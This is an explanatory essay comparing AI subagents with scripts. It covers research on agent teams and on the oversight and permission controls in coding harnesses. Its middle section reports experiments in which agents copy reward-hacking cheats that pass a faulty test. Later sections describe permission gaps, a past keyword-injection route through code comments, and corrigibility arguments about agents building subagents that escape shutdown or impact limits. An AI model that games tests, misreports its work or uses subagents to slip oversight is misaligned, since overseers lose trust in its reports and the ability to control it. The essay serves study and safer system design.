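When agents work as a team, their mistakes may matter less than how they respond to them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and 500 that ended in a right one. Even among the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both groups. But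 the agents stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones.

Part of this difference follows almost by definition, since a debate that recovered from its mistakes would usually not have ended in a wrong answer. The comparisons between designs are more useful. In these debates, which used fairly small open models, a search tool helped more than four extra agents. Letting the agents look up documents cut the failure rate on questions that require several facts from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often overruled a member who had the right answer.

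Pitre and colleagues also found that teams running on one model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but were worse at recovering from errors. They suggest that copies of a model share blind spots, so no agent on the team detects a wrong assumption.

### Agents that make the same choice

In its 2026 experiments with groups of agents, Anthropic saw how alike such copies can be. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the project "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, and more than half chose either a program that simulates rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

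These agents had nearly identical instructions and contexts, and Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more. But subagents that one orchestrator starts for one job are more like the agents in the experiment. If a hundred of them receive the same message about the invoices, an ambiguity in that message could lead most of them to the same mistake. Their errors would then resemble a script's, except that no line of code would contain the cause.

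Identical choices did the most damage when agents had to share something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs for a system with limited capacity and, in some runs, gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote polling programs, which run in the background and repeatedly check whether a job can start. These programs sent requests up to 30 times a second and soon flooded the queue. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

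This failure counts against simple tools as well as against large groups of agents. A polling program is a short script that calls no model, so it is a sensible way for a single agent to avoid using tokens while it waits. Thirty requests a second from one agent might do no harm. But each agent chose the same method without allowing for the others, then left the polling to a program that could not detect how crowded the queue had become. An agent that checked the queue itself would have made far fewer requests, if only because each one would have taken a model call. An agent following a rule to prefer the least agentic means would still have favoured the polling program.

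Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on how to use the system, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to cooperate. A fixed tool that queued jobs and ignored repeated requests would not need their agreement. But someone would have to build it for the whole group, and an agent focused only on its own job has little reason to do so.

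Dividing information among agents can also produce errors that a single agent with all the information would rarely make. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as which candidate to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Similarly, if an orchestrator splits a supplier's letters among four subagents and only one of them reads about a forged receipt, the other three could outvote it. The orchestrator should therefore ask each subagent for the important passages as well as a verdict.

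### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, though most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not do the task as specified.

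Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a file showing the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat, and it raised the rate for the older GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%.

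Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw these cheats in the file copied the method. Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. Agents seem to treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned it in their reasoning. The file also shows how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass, and labeling a cheat "rejected" doesn't remove that information. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the copying.

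Vaid tested networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No submission had a label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share stayed at 12%. Warnings worked much less well when the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with smaller teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

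The habit carried over much more strongly within a conversation than through notes. Agents that stayed in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. A subagent that starts with a short message and no shared record is therefore less exposed to the habit than a team member that reads everyone's work, but it would also miss warnings from other agents.

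These results may not apply to every model or every kind of work. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted one. In another study that Vaid cites, the ranking between companies was reversed, and the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

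Agents sometimes cheated without getting the cheat from another agent. In one experiment, single agents with an empty file cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave team agents an empty file without that sentence, they cheated in only 4 of 68 cases. The automatic test, a simple tool with fixed behaviour, let through every cheat that satisfied it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it also passes hidden tests, and ensuring that honest agents' warnings reach the team before that.

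The arithmetic check on the invoices could cause the same trouble. Some suppliers round the tax on each line, so a correct total can differ from the sum by a penny and fail the check. A subagent might alter a line item to make the figures add up, and other subagents that saw the accepted result might do the same when the difference was £50. A script would not copy this workaround, but it also could not report that the check was wrong.

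## What people can inspect and stop

People can examine a script more fully than a subagent before it runs, because the script's author has already decided every step. A subagent makes its choices while it runs, so people have to do most of their checking then or afterwards.

### Before a run

A programmer can read the invoice script and find out which folder it opens, where it writes its results and whether it connects to the internet. Other software can search the code for the same things. The programmer can also run the script on a copy of the folder, where a mistake does no harm.

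People can read a subagent's instructions, tool list and permissions. These limit what it can do, but they don't determine which files it will open or when it will decide it has finished. People can still estimate its error rate by testing it on sample invoices, as they would with a script. The estimate is less useful for any single invoice, because the subagent may handle the same invoice differently next time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that agents made different decisions from run to run even with identical prompts.

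The model may change too. A subagent's definition in Claude Code can name its model by an alias such as "opus", which may later point to a newer version. A company that tested the subagent in November could therefore be using a different model in January, unless it specified the exact version. Scripts have a similar problem when someone updates a library they depend on, and programmers also deal with it by specifying the exact version.

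People often can't inspect the harness either. Rombaut left Claude Code out of his comparison of coding agents because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without publishing the source code. Users can read the documentation and test the permissions but can't read the code that enforces them. A script that Claude Code writes can run without Claude Code, so the script's users don't have to rely on that hidden code.

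### During a run

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes four layers of control: instructions, permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation. Only the last three are enforced. A model may not follow an instruction to stay out of the payroll folder, but a permission rule blocks a call to open it, and a sandbox restricts what a program can reach, whatever the model outputs.

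Permission rules give people more control over a subagent than over a script. Each of a subagent's actions is a separate tool call, and the harness can check every one. A script usually runs through a single tool call, so the rules apply to the command that starts it but not to what it does afterward. If line 80 of the script deletes a file, only a sandbox or the limits of the user's account can prevent the deletion.

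Checking every call can take a lot of time. If a subagent needs ten calls for each of the 60 letters with missing deposits, and the user spends ten seconds approving each one, the 600 approvals would take an hour and forty minutes. The user would probably stop reading them carefully long before the end. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a compromise in which rules cover the routine calls and the developer's code handles the rest as they come up. For the letters, the rules could allow the subagent to read anything in the invoice folder, so the user would only have to consider unusual requests.

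A script's progress is easier to follow than a subagent's because the script can print how many invoices it has finished and how many exceptions it has found. If exceptions suddenly rise, the user has an obvious reason to stop the script. The user can also open a subagent's transcript and send corrections, but nobody can follow 20 transcripts at once. Anthropic monitors its research agents partly by looking for patterns in their decisions and interactions, which it can do without reading the conversations.

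A user can stop a script immediately, although any payments it has already made still stand. A user can also stop a subagent in Claude Code, and the harness will not deliver any messages the main agent sends it afterward. But work that the subagent started may continue, so anyone who wants to stop a whole job has to know everything the job has started. According to Anthropic, a subagent can leave a shell command running after its turn ends, and in some configurations a subagent's own subagent can outlast it.

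### How permissions pass to a subagent

In Claude Code, a subagent starts with most of the main agent's tools unless its definition gives it a shorter list. The harness removes a few tools, including the one for asking the user a question, from every subagent except a fork. A fork copies the whole conversation and keeps the main agent's exact set of tools. If the company's settings forbid a command, such as one that publishes code, the ban applies to the main agent and all its subagents.

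A permission mode determines which calls need a person's approval. A subagent's definition can set its own mode, but the main conversation's mode often overrides it:

| Main conversation's mode | Subagent's mode |
|---|---|
| Skip permission prompts | Same, whatever its definition sets |
| Accept file edits automatically | Same, whatever its definition sets |
| Let a classifier review actions | Same, whatever its definition sets |
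| Plan without making changes | Same, except for some members of agent teams |
| Ask the user, or refuse anything that would need asking | The mode in its definition, but it can't skip permission prompts |

In the last row, a subagent can have looser permissions than the agent that started it. If the main agent has to ask before editing a file, a subagent defined to accept edits automatically can still edit without asking. A user who sees the main agent ask about every edit may not expect this. In the system that Zhou and colleagues built with types, a parent could only tighten its subagents' limits. Claude Code can also prevent tightening. When the main conversation accepts edits automatically, a subagent's definition can't bring the prompts back, so the developer has to remove its editing tools to restrict it.

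When a subagent running in the background needs approval, the request appears in the main conversation with the subagent's name. If the user's answer lasts for the rest of the session, it applies to the main agent too.

In Claude Code, subagents can by default start their own subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation. A company can restrict an agent that runs the main session to certain kinds of subagent, such as an invoice reader and a contract searcher. If it puts the same list in a subagent's definition, Claude Code ignores the list and lets the subagent start other kinds. To prevent this, the company can block particular kinds in its general settings or remove the subagent's ability to start any subagents.

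Written instructions are even less reliable. Most subagents load the project's instruction file, but the built-in Explore and Plan subagents skip it to save time and money. An instruction there to avoid the payroll folder might never reach an Explore subagent. Anthropic advises users to repeat any essential rule when they ask Claude to delegate. A permission rule blocking the folder would still apply, and no message from another agent can change a subagent's permission settings or count as the user's approval.

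### Replays, traces and summaries

If the accountant finds a wrong total, a programmer can rerun the script on that invoice, get the same wrong total and print the intermediate values to find the cause. This works if the script calls no model and the programmer has the same inputs. If the script reads a live database, the programmer needs a saved copy of the data from the original run.

Rerunning a subagent may not explain a wrong answer, because the new run may produce the right one. People have to read the trace to find the cause. When users of Anthropic's research system complained that agents were missing obvious information, the engineers needed full tracing to find out whether the cause was bad searches, poor sources or failed tools.

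The orchestrator doesn't normally see that trace. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* explains that only the subagent's final message returns to the agent that started it, which may summarise that message for the user. Suppose the electrician asks for £900, and the subagent finds two earlier letters, one mentioning a deposit of £200 and the other £260. It decides that the second letter corrected the first and returns "Total due: £640". The orchestrator doesn't learn that the letters gave different deposits, and if it tells the user that it has resolved all 60 letters, the user won't know either.

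A summary can also leave out failed attempts and side effects, such as a file the subagent renamed. Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings. It also adds a header stating that any instructions in the report don't come from the user. These measures help against instructions an attacker has planted, but they can't restore a fact the subagent omitted.

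The orchestrator can ask the subagent to name each relevant file and quote the passage that supports the answer. A short script can then confirm that the passages are in those files. This would catch an invented quotation, but not a second deposit letter that the subagent never mentioned. Longer reports also use up some of the context that delegation was meant to save. In Gu and Lin's experiments, much of the saving came from instructions that included a limit of 150 words per report.

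Claude Code keeps each subagent's full transcript in a separate file. A subagent's messages also carry an identifier for the call that started it, so software can trace which agent started which. But Claude Code deletes these transcripts after 30 days by default, while a saved script remains until someone deletes it. If the accountant finds the £640 error at the end of the quarter, the transcript that would explain it may be gone, unless the company has changed the default.

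### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers have tested whether models can read a trace and identify the mistake that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the main benchmark for this, Who&When. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each run, experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for finding the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step was right 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

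Newer models do little better when researchers simply show them the log. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested five recent models on the task. They found the right step in 3% to 12% of runs from a hand-built system and 11% to 22% of runs from automatically generated systems. Most of the progress has come from methods that break the task into smaller questions.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on Who&When. Its software first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks the steps that may have gone wrong and traces each suspected error back to its source and forward to its effects. A model then chooses the decisive step. In one run, agents had to count the films that two rankings shared. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place and used the one below it, so the answer at step 19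 was five films instead of six. The software correctly chose step 16. With this method, the model GLM-5.2 found the right step in 52.7% of runs, compared with 17.9% when it read the whole log and answered directly.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) focuses on the points where one step uses information from another. A model judges whether the later step used the information faithfully, which helps distinguish the agent that made a mistake from agents that only passed it on. Adding these judgements raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where the researchers tested it. Knowing only which steps were connected did not help consistently. Processing all 1,228 runs in the study cost about $1.90.

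*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a method that also checks for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed approach. Without this check, step accuracy on the automatically generated systems fell from 50% to 33%.

The table combines the two parts of Who&When, weighted by their number of runs. It also includes results from two newer benchmarks.

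| Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best results in the original paper | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When | Guo and colleagues | 64% | 47% |
| Who&When | *Error-Propagation Modeling* | 69% | 45% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 811 runs of one system | Guo and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.9% |
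| TraceElephant, 220 runs | Best method on recorded traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The high scores on *Who&When Pro* warrant some caution. *Who&When Pro* creates its failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the researchers know exactly where each run went wrong. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of the 811 runs, a mismatch between two parts of the log revealed the inserted step. They still got 80.9% after removing this clue, which suggests that inserted errors are easier to find than the ones agents make on their own.

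*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used TraceElephant to compare complete traces with logs of only the agents' outputs, without their inputs or the system details. With only the outputs, accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. Someone who had only the subagents' summaries would have even less information. Rerunning parts of the failed job to test possible causes raised step accuracy to 33.3%. In all these tests, the method was given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, step accuracy on the recorded traces fell to 26.1%.

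Long agent traces seem to be hard to diagnose whether or not the agent delegates, so these results are a weaker argument against delegation than they may appear. One of the three systems that Chen and colleagues tested, SWE-Agent, is a single agent, and the same method found the right step in 29.6% of its runs, about as often as it did for the teams. None of these benchmarks includes ordinary scripts, so they don't measure how much easier a script would be to diagnose.

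People also disagree about what caused a failure. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators agreed almost perfectly on the decisive step in runs averaging 29 steps, scoring 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement). On programming runs averaging 120 steps, they scored 0.67. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations and that benchmarks that accept only one underrate the models. An approximate answer can still be useful. The best method on Who&When chose a step within three of the marked one in 72% of runs, so a person who read the chosen step and the three on either side would usually find the mistake.

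### Constraints on agents that create other agents

An agent can obey a limit while something it has created does not. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) raises this problem in asking how to design an agent that lets people shut it down. One of its requirements is that the agent create other agents only if they also obey a shutdown command.

They examined a scheme in which the agent has no reason either to prevent a shutdown or to cause one. For an action *a*, let *N*(*a*) be the score the agent expects for its normal work if nobody presses the shutdown button, and *S*(*a*) the score it expects for shutting down if somebody does. The scheme adds a correction of *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*) whenever somebody presses the button. If the chance of that is *p*, the agent's expected score is:

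(1 − *p*)*N*(*a*) + *p*[*S*(*a*) + *N*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)] = *N*(*a*)

The chance *p* of a shutdown no longer affects the agent's choices, so the agent gains nothing by making a shutdown more or less likely. But the agent also ignores everything else that matters only after someone presses the button, including whether its subagents would stop. If a subagent without a stop command would finish slightly sooner, the agent would build that one.

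In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong describes a related gap in impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Some of these measures base the penalty on how much an action changes the agent's own ability to achieve various goals. An agent that gained a lot of power would receive a large penalty. But it could instead build a subagent that pursued its goal while keeping the original agent about as capable as if it had done nothing. The subagent might become very powerful, but the penalty would stay small because it is based only on the original agent's abilities.

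Both arguments show that a limit can fail because of how people define it, even if the agent follows it exactly. Claude Code's list of permitted subagents has a much milder form of this weakness, since it applies to the main agent and not to the agents below it. Neither argument is evidence about how today's agents behave, because language models don't choose actions by maximising a formula like the one discussed here, and a harness can enforce limits from outside.

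Suppose the invoice agent may pay up to £500 without approval. To apply that limit to everything the agent creates, the company would have to decide whether each subagent gets its own £500 or they all share one allowance. With separate allowances, ten subagents could pay out £5,000. A shared allowance needs a fixed tool to keep the running total, because each subagent has a separate context that doesn't include what the others have spent.

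The company would also have to define what counts as the agent's creation. A rule about subagents would miss a script that the agent schedules for midnight, or a request it sends to an agent that was already running. It is safer to limit the effect, in this case money leaving the account, whatever causes it. The rule should also specify how long the limit lasts, who may relax it and how an order to stop reaches everything that is still running.

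OpenAI's 2025 rules covered part of this by requiring subagents to stay within the same scope and obey the same requests to stop. Unlike a limit enforced by the bank, these rules depend on each model following them. But even enforced limits can have gaps. For example, Claude Code refuses to start another subagent when 20 are already running, but it doesn't check that limit when an agent resumes a finished one.

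### When scripts are harder to oversee

A readable script helps people check an agent's work only if someone reads it. Suppose an agent writes 3,000 lines of code to handle every supplier's format, and a programmer can review 300 lines an hour. At $60 an hour, the review would cost $600, six times as much as having subagents read all 2,000 invoices at the earlier price. The company would probably skip the review. It could still test the code and run it in a sandbox, but it would know less about the script than if someone had read it. An agent that wants people to check its work should keep the script short, even if that means sending more of the unusual invoices to a model.

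Scripts can also keep running after people stop checking them. A subagent in Claude Code works within one session, while a scheduled script may run every month for years, using a password that nobody has reviewed since the first run. Each scheduled script should therefore have a named owner and an expiry date. Scheduling an agent instead could be worse. Soldani warns that Claude Code's scheduled routines run with every credential connected to the account, and that a classifier may approve their actions in place of a person.

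A subagent that can only read files can be safer than a script that runs with all of the user's permissions, but this is a reason to restrict the script as well. If both have the same restrictions, the script still has the advantage that people can find out beforehand what it will do.

The best argument for the subagent is that it can stop when something looks wrong. One of the free-text letters might ask the company to send its payment to a new bank account. A script would catch this only if its author had included a check for it, but a subagent might recognise a possible fraud without specific instructions. Since most subagents in Claude Code can't ask the user questions, it would have to mention the new account in its report and rely on the main agent to raise it with the accountant.

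## How current systems decide when to delegate

In working systems, the decision to delegate can come from a developer's code, a fixed limit in the harness, written instructions for the model, or the model's training. Most systems combine several of these. Rombaut compared 13 coding agents and found that five could start subagents, and that these five differed in who controlled the decision. Most of them do not present a script as an alternative to delegating.

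### Developers' code and fixed limits

A developer can decide whether to delegate before a model sees the task. In one arrangement Anthropic recommends, one agent drafts a reply to each customer support request and a second agent checks it. The second agent compares the facts with the company's records, judges the tone and confirms that the reply covers every issue the customer raised. Anthropic warns that a checker asked only whether a reply is "good" will approve whatever it receives. If the second agent rejects the draft, the code sends its comments back to the first agent, and this repeats until the second agent accepts a draft or the process reaches the limit on rounds, so neither agent chooses whether to involve the other.

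Only the developer, not the agents, can substitute a script here. For example, if every reply must include the customer's ticket number, the developer can check for it with a line of ordinary code and leave the second agent to check the tone.

A harness can also block some delegations. *LCM* (2026) describes a system for managing long contexts in which a subagent must list the work it is handing over and the work it is keeping before it can delegate. If it can't name anything it is keeping, the harness rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly. This prevents a chain of agents from each passing the whole job to the next. The main agent is exempt, as is any call that divides work among several subagents at once. A subagent could also get around the check by inventing something small to keep, such as writing the summary. The two lists still give a person a written record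 to check, as a required reason for delegating would, but they cover only how the work was divided. The subagent never has to explain why a script wouldn't be enough.

Other limits favour scripts by preventing agents from delegating. Codex removes the tools for starting agents once a chain of subagents reaches its maximum depth, according to Rombaut. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a mode of Claude Code in which a lead agent directs workers that can use only 16 tools. Two of these run shell commands, and none starts an agent. A worker with a repetitive job can therefore write a script for it but can't delegate it.

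Harnesses can also make delegation easy. *Harness Engineering* describes a Codex tool that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet file. The tool limits how many subagents run at once and how long they run, requires them all to return results in the same format, and then merges the results. The invoice agent could list all 2,000 files in a spreadsheet and delegate them in one call. At the earlier prices, that would cost $100, compared with $21 for a script that sends only the free-text invoices to a model. The tool would suit the sixty letters with missing deposits much better, because each letter needs a search.

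### Written instructions in coding agents

In Claude Code and Codex, the model reads a description of the tool that starts subagents and decides whether to use it. Park and colleagues reproduce the descriptions from October 2026 in full.

Anthropic's general advice to Claude is "When in doubt, don't spawn," and it warns that a new agent "costs more than it looks". Details get lost in Claude's message to the agent and in the summary that comes back. The agent reports its mistakes as confidently as its findings, and it tends to confirm any theory Claude gives it to check. Anthropic tells Claude to delegate independent work that can run in parallel, side tasks that shouldn't hold up the user's main job, and questions that would take reading across several files. Claude should do the work itself if the work needs only a handful of tool calls or if Claude already knows what it is looking for.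 Anthropic adds that if Claude can't write a clear message, it doesn't understand the task well enough to delegate it.

Another part of the same prompt supports the opposite choice. Anthropic says to use the general-purpose subagent when Claude isn't confident of finding the right file or keyword in the first few tries. A model in that position is in doubt, so the instructions could support either choice.

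OpenAI is stricter about permission. Codex must not start subagents unless the user, the project's instruction file or a skill explicitly asks for them, and a request for thorough research or detailed analysis doesn't count. Once it has permission, Codex should first identify the subtask its next step depends on and do it itself. It should also keep any work that is urgent, closely tied to the rest of the task, or too difficult to delegate well. It can delegate well-defined side tasks that run while it does something else. If several subagents edit code, each should have its own set of files.

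*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) prints the instructions for OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. They include a guide to choosing between tools and subagents. For example, the agent should search directly for a function called handleError, but start a subagent that explores code if it needs to explain how a program's login system works.

| | Claude Code | Codex | OpenDev |
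|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user have to ask first? | No | Yes | No |
| Work to keep | A handful of tool calls, or a known target | The next step, and urgent, closely connected or very difficult work | One to three tool calls, or a single file |
| Work to delegate | Parallel work, side tasks, reading across several files | Well-defined side tasks, preferably code changes | Five or more tool calls, several files, specialised jobs |
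| Is a script listed as an alternative to a subagent? | No | No | No |

Anthropic, Bui and OpenAI disagree about which work to delegate. Anthropic and Bui send broad reading to subagents, which keeps file contents out of the main agent's context. OpenAI prefers to delegate a limited code change rather than read-only exploration. Earlier experiments give some support to both approaches. Gu and Lin saved money by delegating investigation, while Samway and colleagues found that the best work to delegate was planning on one benchmark and writing code on another. Bui also tells the agent to delegate complex tasks, while OpenAI tells it to keep the most difficult ones.

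Counting tool calls is a poor way to decide how to handle the invoices, because the count depends on the method. Opening them one by one takes at least 2,000 calls and touches 2,000 files, so Bui's guide points to a subagent. An agent that writes a script may need only a dozen calls, most of them to read samples and run tests. The agent can't use the count to choose a method unless it has already considered the script.

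Models don't need to be told that they can write scripts. Park and colleagues gave several models 100 programming and command-line tasks in a harness with no system prompt and a shell as the only working tool. The models did about as well as in Claude Code or Codex, and in some cases better. In the traces, they chained commands and wrote scripts on their own. But a model that writes scripts well may still delegate without considering a script, and none of the three sets of instructions prompts it to compare the two options.

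Bui tells OpenDev's agent not to "create helpers or abstractions for one-time operations". The rule is presumably about code that stays in the user's project, but a model could read it as a reason not to write a throwaway script for the invoices. In advice written for people, Soldani recommends using a script or a hook (a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point) for actions that should happen the same way every time.

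Models differ in how they delegate, even when all of them can. In tests by Li and colleagues of coding agents with subagents available, the average run started 6.7 subagents on easy tasks, 7.5 on medium ones and 15.8 on hard ones. Most of the increase came from LoopsBench, a benchmark of very long tasks, which supplied 14.6% of the hard tasks but 62.9% of the subagents used on them. The agents started about 68 subagents for each LoopsBench task in the hard group and about seven for each of the other hard tasks, roughly the same as for an easy task. They therefore seem to have responded more to a task's length than to its difficulty. Codex delegated less than the others, with an average peak of 1.2 to 3.0 subagents at a time, depending on the type of task, because the main agent often did part of the programming itself.

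### Dynamic workflows

Anthropic has stricter rules for dynamic workflows, the Claude Code feature in which the model writes a program that starts subagents. By default, Claude may run one only if the user asks for it, in plain words or with the keyword "ultracode", or uses a command or skill that calls for one. If a task would clearly benefit from a workflow but none of these conditions is met, Claude can describe what the workflow would do, estimate the cost and ask the user whether to run it.

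The keyword works only when a person types it. Anthropic notes that earlier versions also accepted it from other sources, including comments on proposed code changes that another program passed into the conversation. An outsider who could post such a comment might have started a large run at the user's expense.

Because the program controls what runs next, users can save it as a command and repeat the same sequence on new inputs. A saved workflow is therefore a reusable tool, although it still depends on agents to do the work.

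By default, Claude Code advises the model to use fewer than ten agents, or fewer than five on the Pro plan. It enforces a much higher default limit of 16 agents running at once, which users can raise to 256. If a workflow schedules more than 25 agents or looks likely to use more than 1.5 million tokens, Claude Code displays a warning but lets the run continue.

A workflow's program can't open files, so it couldn't read the invoices. It could start one subagent to write and run an ordinary invoice script, then divide the sixty difficult letters among eight more, which would stay within the guideline. But the main agent could write the invoice script itself. The workflow helps only with the letters, by making sure each one goes to exactly one subagent.

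The program can also lose work without reporting an error. When a subagent fails, the program usually receives an empty value in place of a result, and the last line of Anthropic's sample program removes empty values. If Claude copied that pattern for the letters, any letter whose subagent failed would be missing from the totals. A programmer could spot the problem by reading the code and add a line that compares the number of results with the number of letters. It would be much harder to notice that an orchestrator had left out a letter during a long conversation.

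Restarting a run can also repeat finished work. Claude Code reuses the saved results of subagents that finished, but if one failed, it reruns that subagent and every one that started after it. If a workflow used sixty subagents, one per letter, and the third failed, a restart would rerun 58 of them.

Anthropic contrasts these programs with static workflows, which developers write in advance. A static workflow has to handle every case that might come up, so it tends to be generic, while Claude can write a program for the job at hand. But people may have had months of using a static workflow to find its faults, whereas a program Claude has just written is untested.

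Users can also let Claude decide when to use workflows, through a setting also called "ultracode". Claude then plans a workflow for every substantial task and may run several for one request. The setting also turns off the large-run warning and the limit on how many ordinary subagents can run at once. In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude Code skips the approval it would normally request before the first workflow. Users who let Claude decide therefore lose several signs that it is choosing badly. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* recommends auto mode for workflows but advises starting with a small task, because workflows can use many more tokens than an ordinary session.

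### Anthropic's research system and its later advice

Anthropic was one of the main advocates of using several agents. In June 2025 it described how the research feature in its Claude app works. A lead agent plans the work and starts subagents that search different parts of a question at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 leading and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The subagents found the answer by dividing the companies among themselves, while the single agent failed after a slow, step-by-step search.

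Anthropic also reported that multi-agent systems typically used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about four times for a single agent). On a test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results, so much of the 90.2% improvement may have come from more searching. Anthropic largely accepted this, and valued separate contexts because they let a system use more tokens than one agent could. It considered the extra tokens worthwhile only for valuable tasks, and thought most programming was a poor fit because fewer parts of it could run in parallel.

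Early versions of Anthropic's system delegated too readily, and some started 50 subagents for a simple question. Others gave vague instructions. When a lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis and two others repeated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then added rules to the lead agent's prompt. Finding a simple fact needed one agent and three to ten tool calls, a direct comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. The lead agent also had to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits.

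In April 2026, Anthropic advised most teams that had decided on several agents to start with an orchestrator and subagents. By October 22, its emphasis had shifted, and its *Building agents* (2026) explained when to fold subagents into the main agent's loop. Diane Sarkis, its author, recommends replacing many routers, planners and specialist subagents with one agent that loads skills and tools as needed. In comparisons across several companies, this design often gave better results than a team of subagents or a single agent with an enormous prompt, and in many cases it was also cheaper and faster.

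One company put about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single service for customers, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and the time spent passing requests between subagents annoyed users. Sarkis also describes a design that many companies propose, which sorts requests by intent, runs a fixed series of reasoning steps, divides users into groups and puts an orchestrator on top. The usual feedback is that the model no longer needs most of this structure, and that one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most of the work. Sarkis suspects that many of these systems copy the company's organisation chart, with one subagent for each department.

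Anthropic would still use subagents in any of three situations:

- A single agent's performance measurably declines because its context has become too full.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- A single agent has trouble choosing the right tools, or its instructions conflict.

The parallel-work condition applies to the sixty letters because each letter needs its own search and the agent doesn't need the details once it has the total. The full-context condition would require a test, such as comparing the agent's error rates on the first hundred and last hundred invoices. Conflicting instructions might become a problem if the same agent also answered suppliers' complaints, since it would need to be strict about the figures and conciliatory in its replies.

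The evidence for this advice comes from Anthropic's own customers, and without figures it is hard to judge what words such as "frequently" mean. A company that rebuilds its system is likely to improve the prompts or switch to a newer model at the same time, which could explain some of the gain. Self-interest doesn't obviously explain the advice, because customers who use fewer tokens pay Anthropic less. Anthropic hasn't abandoned its earlier position either, as Sarkis cites the research system as a good use of subagents and recommends them for checking work and separating permissions.

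The advice also supports the preference for simple methods only in part. The data tools fit that preference well, but removing a fixed series of steps gives the model more decisions to make during the run. Although Sarkis argues for fewer agents, a single agent with no fixed steps can have more agency than a pipeline of several models. For the regular invoices, merging a subagent into the main loop would help only if the main agent then wrote a script instead of reading every file itself.

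### Moonshot's swarms

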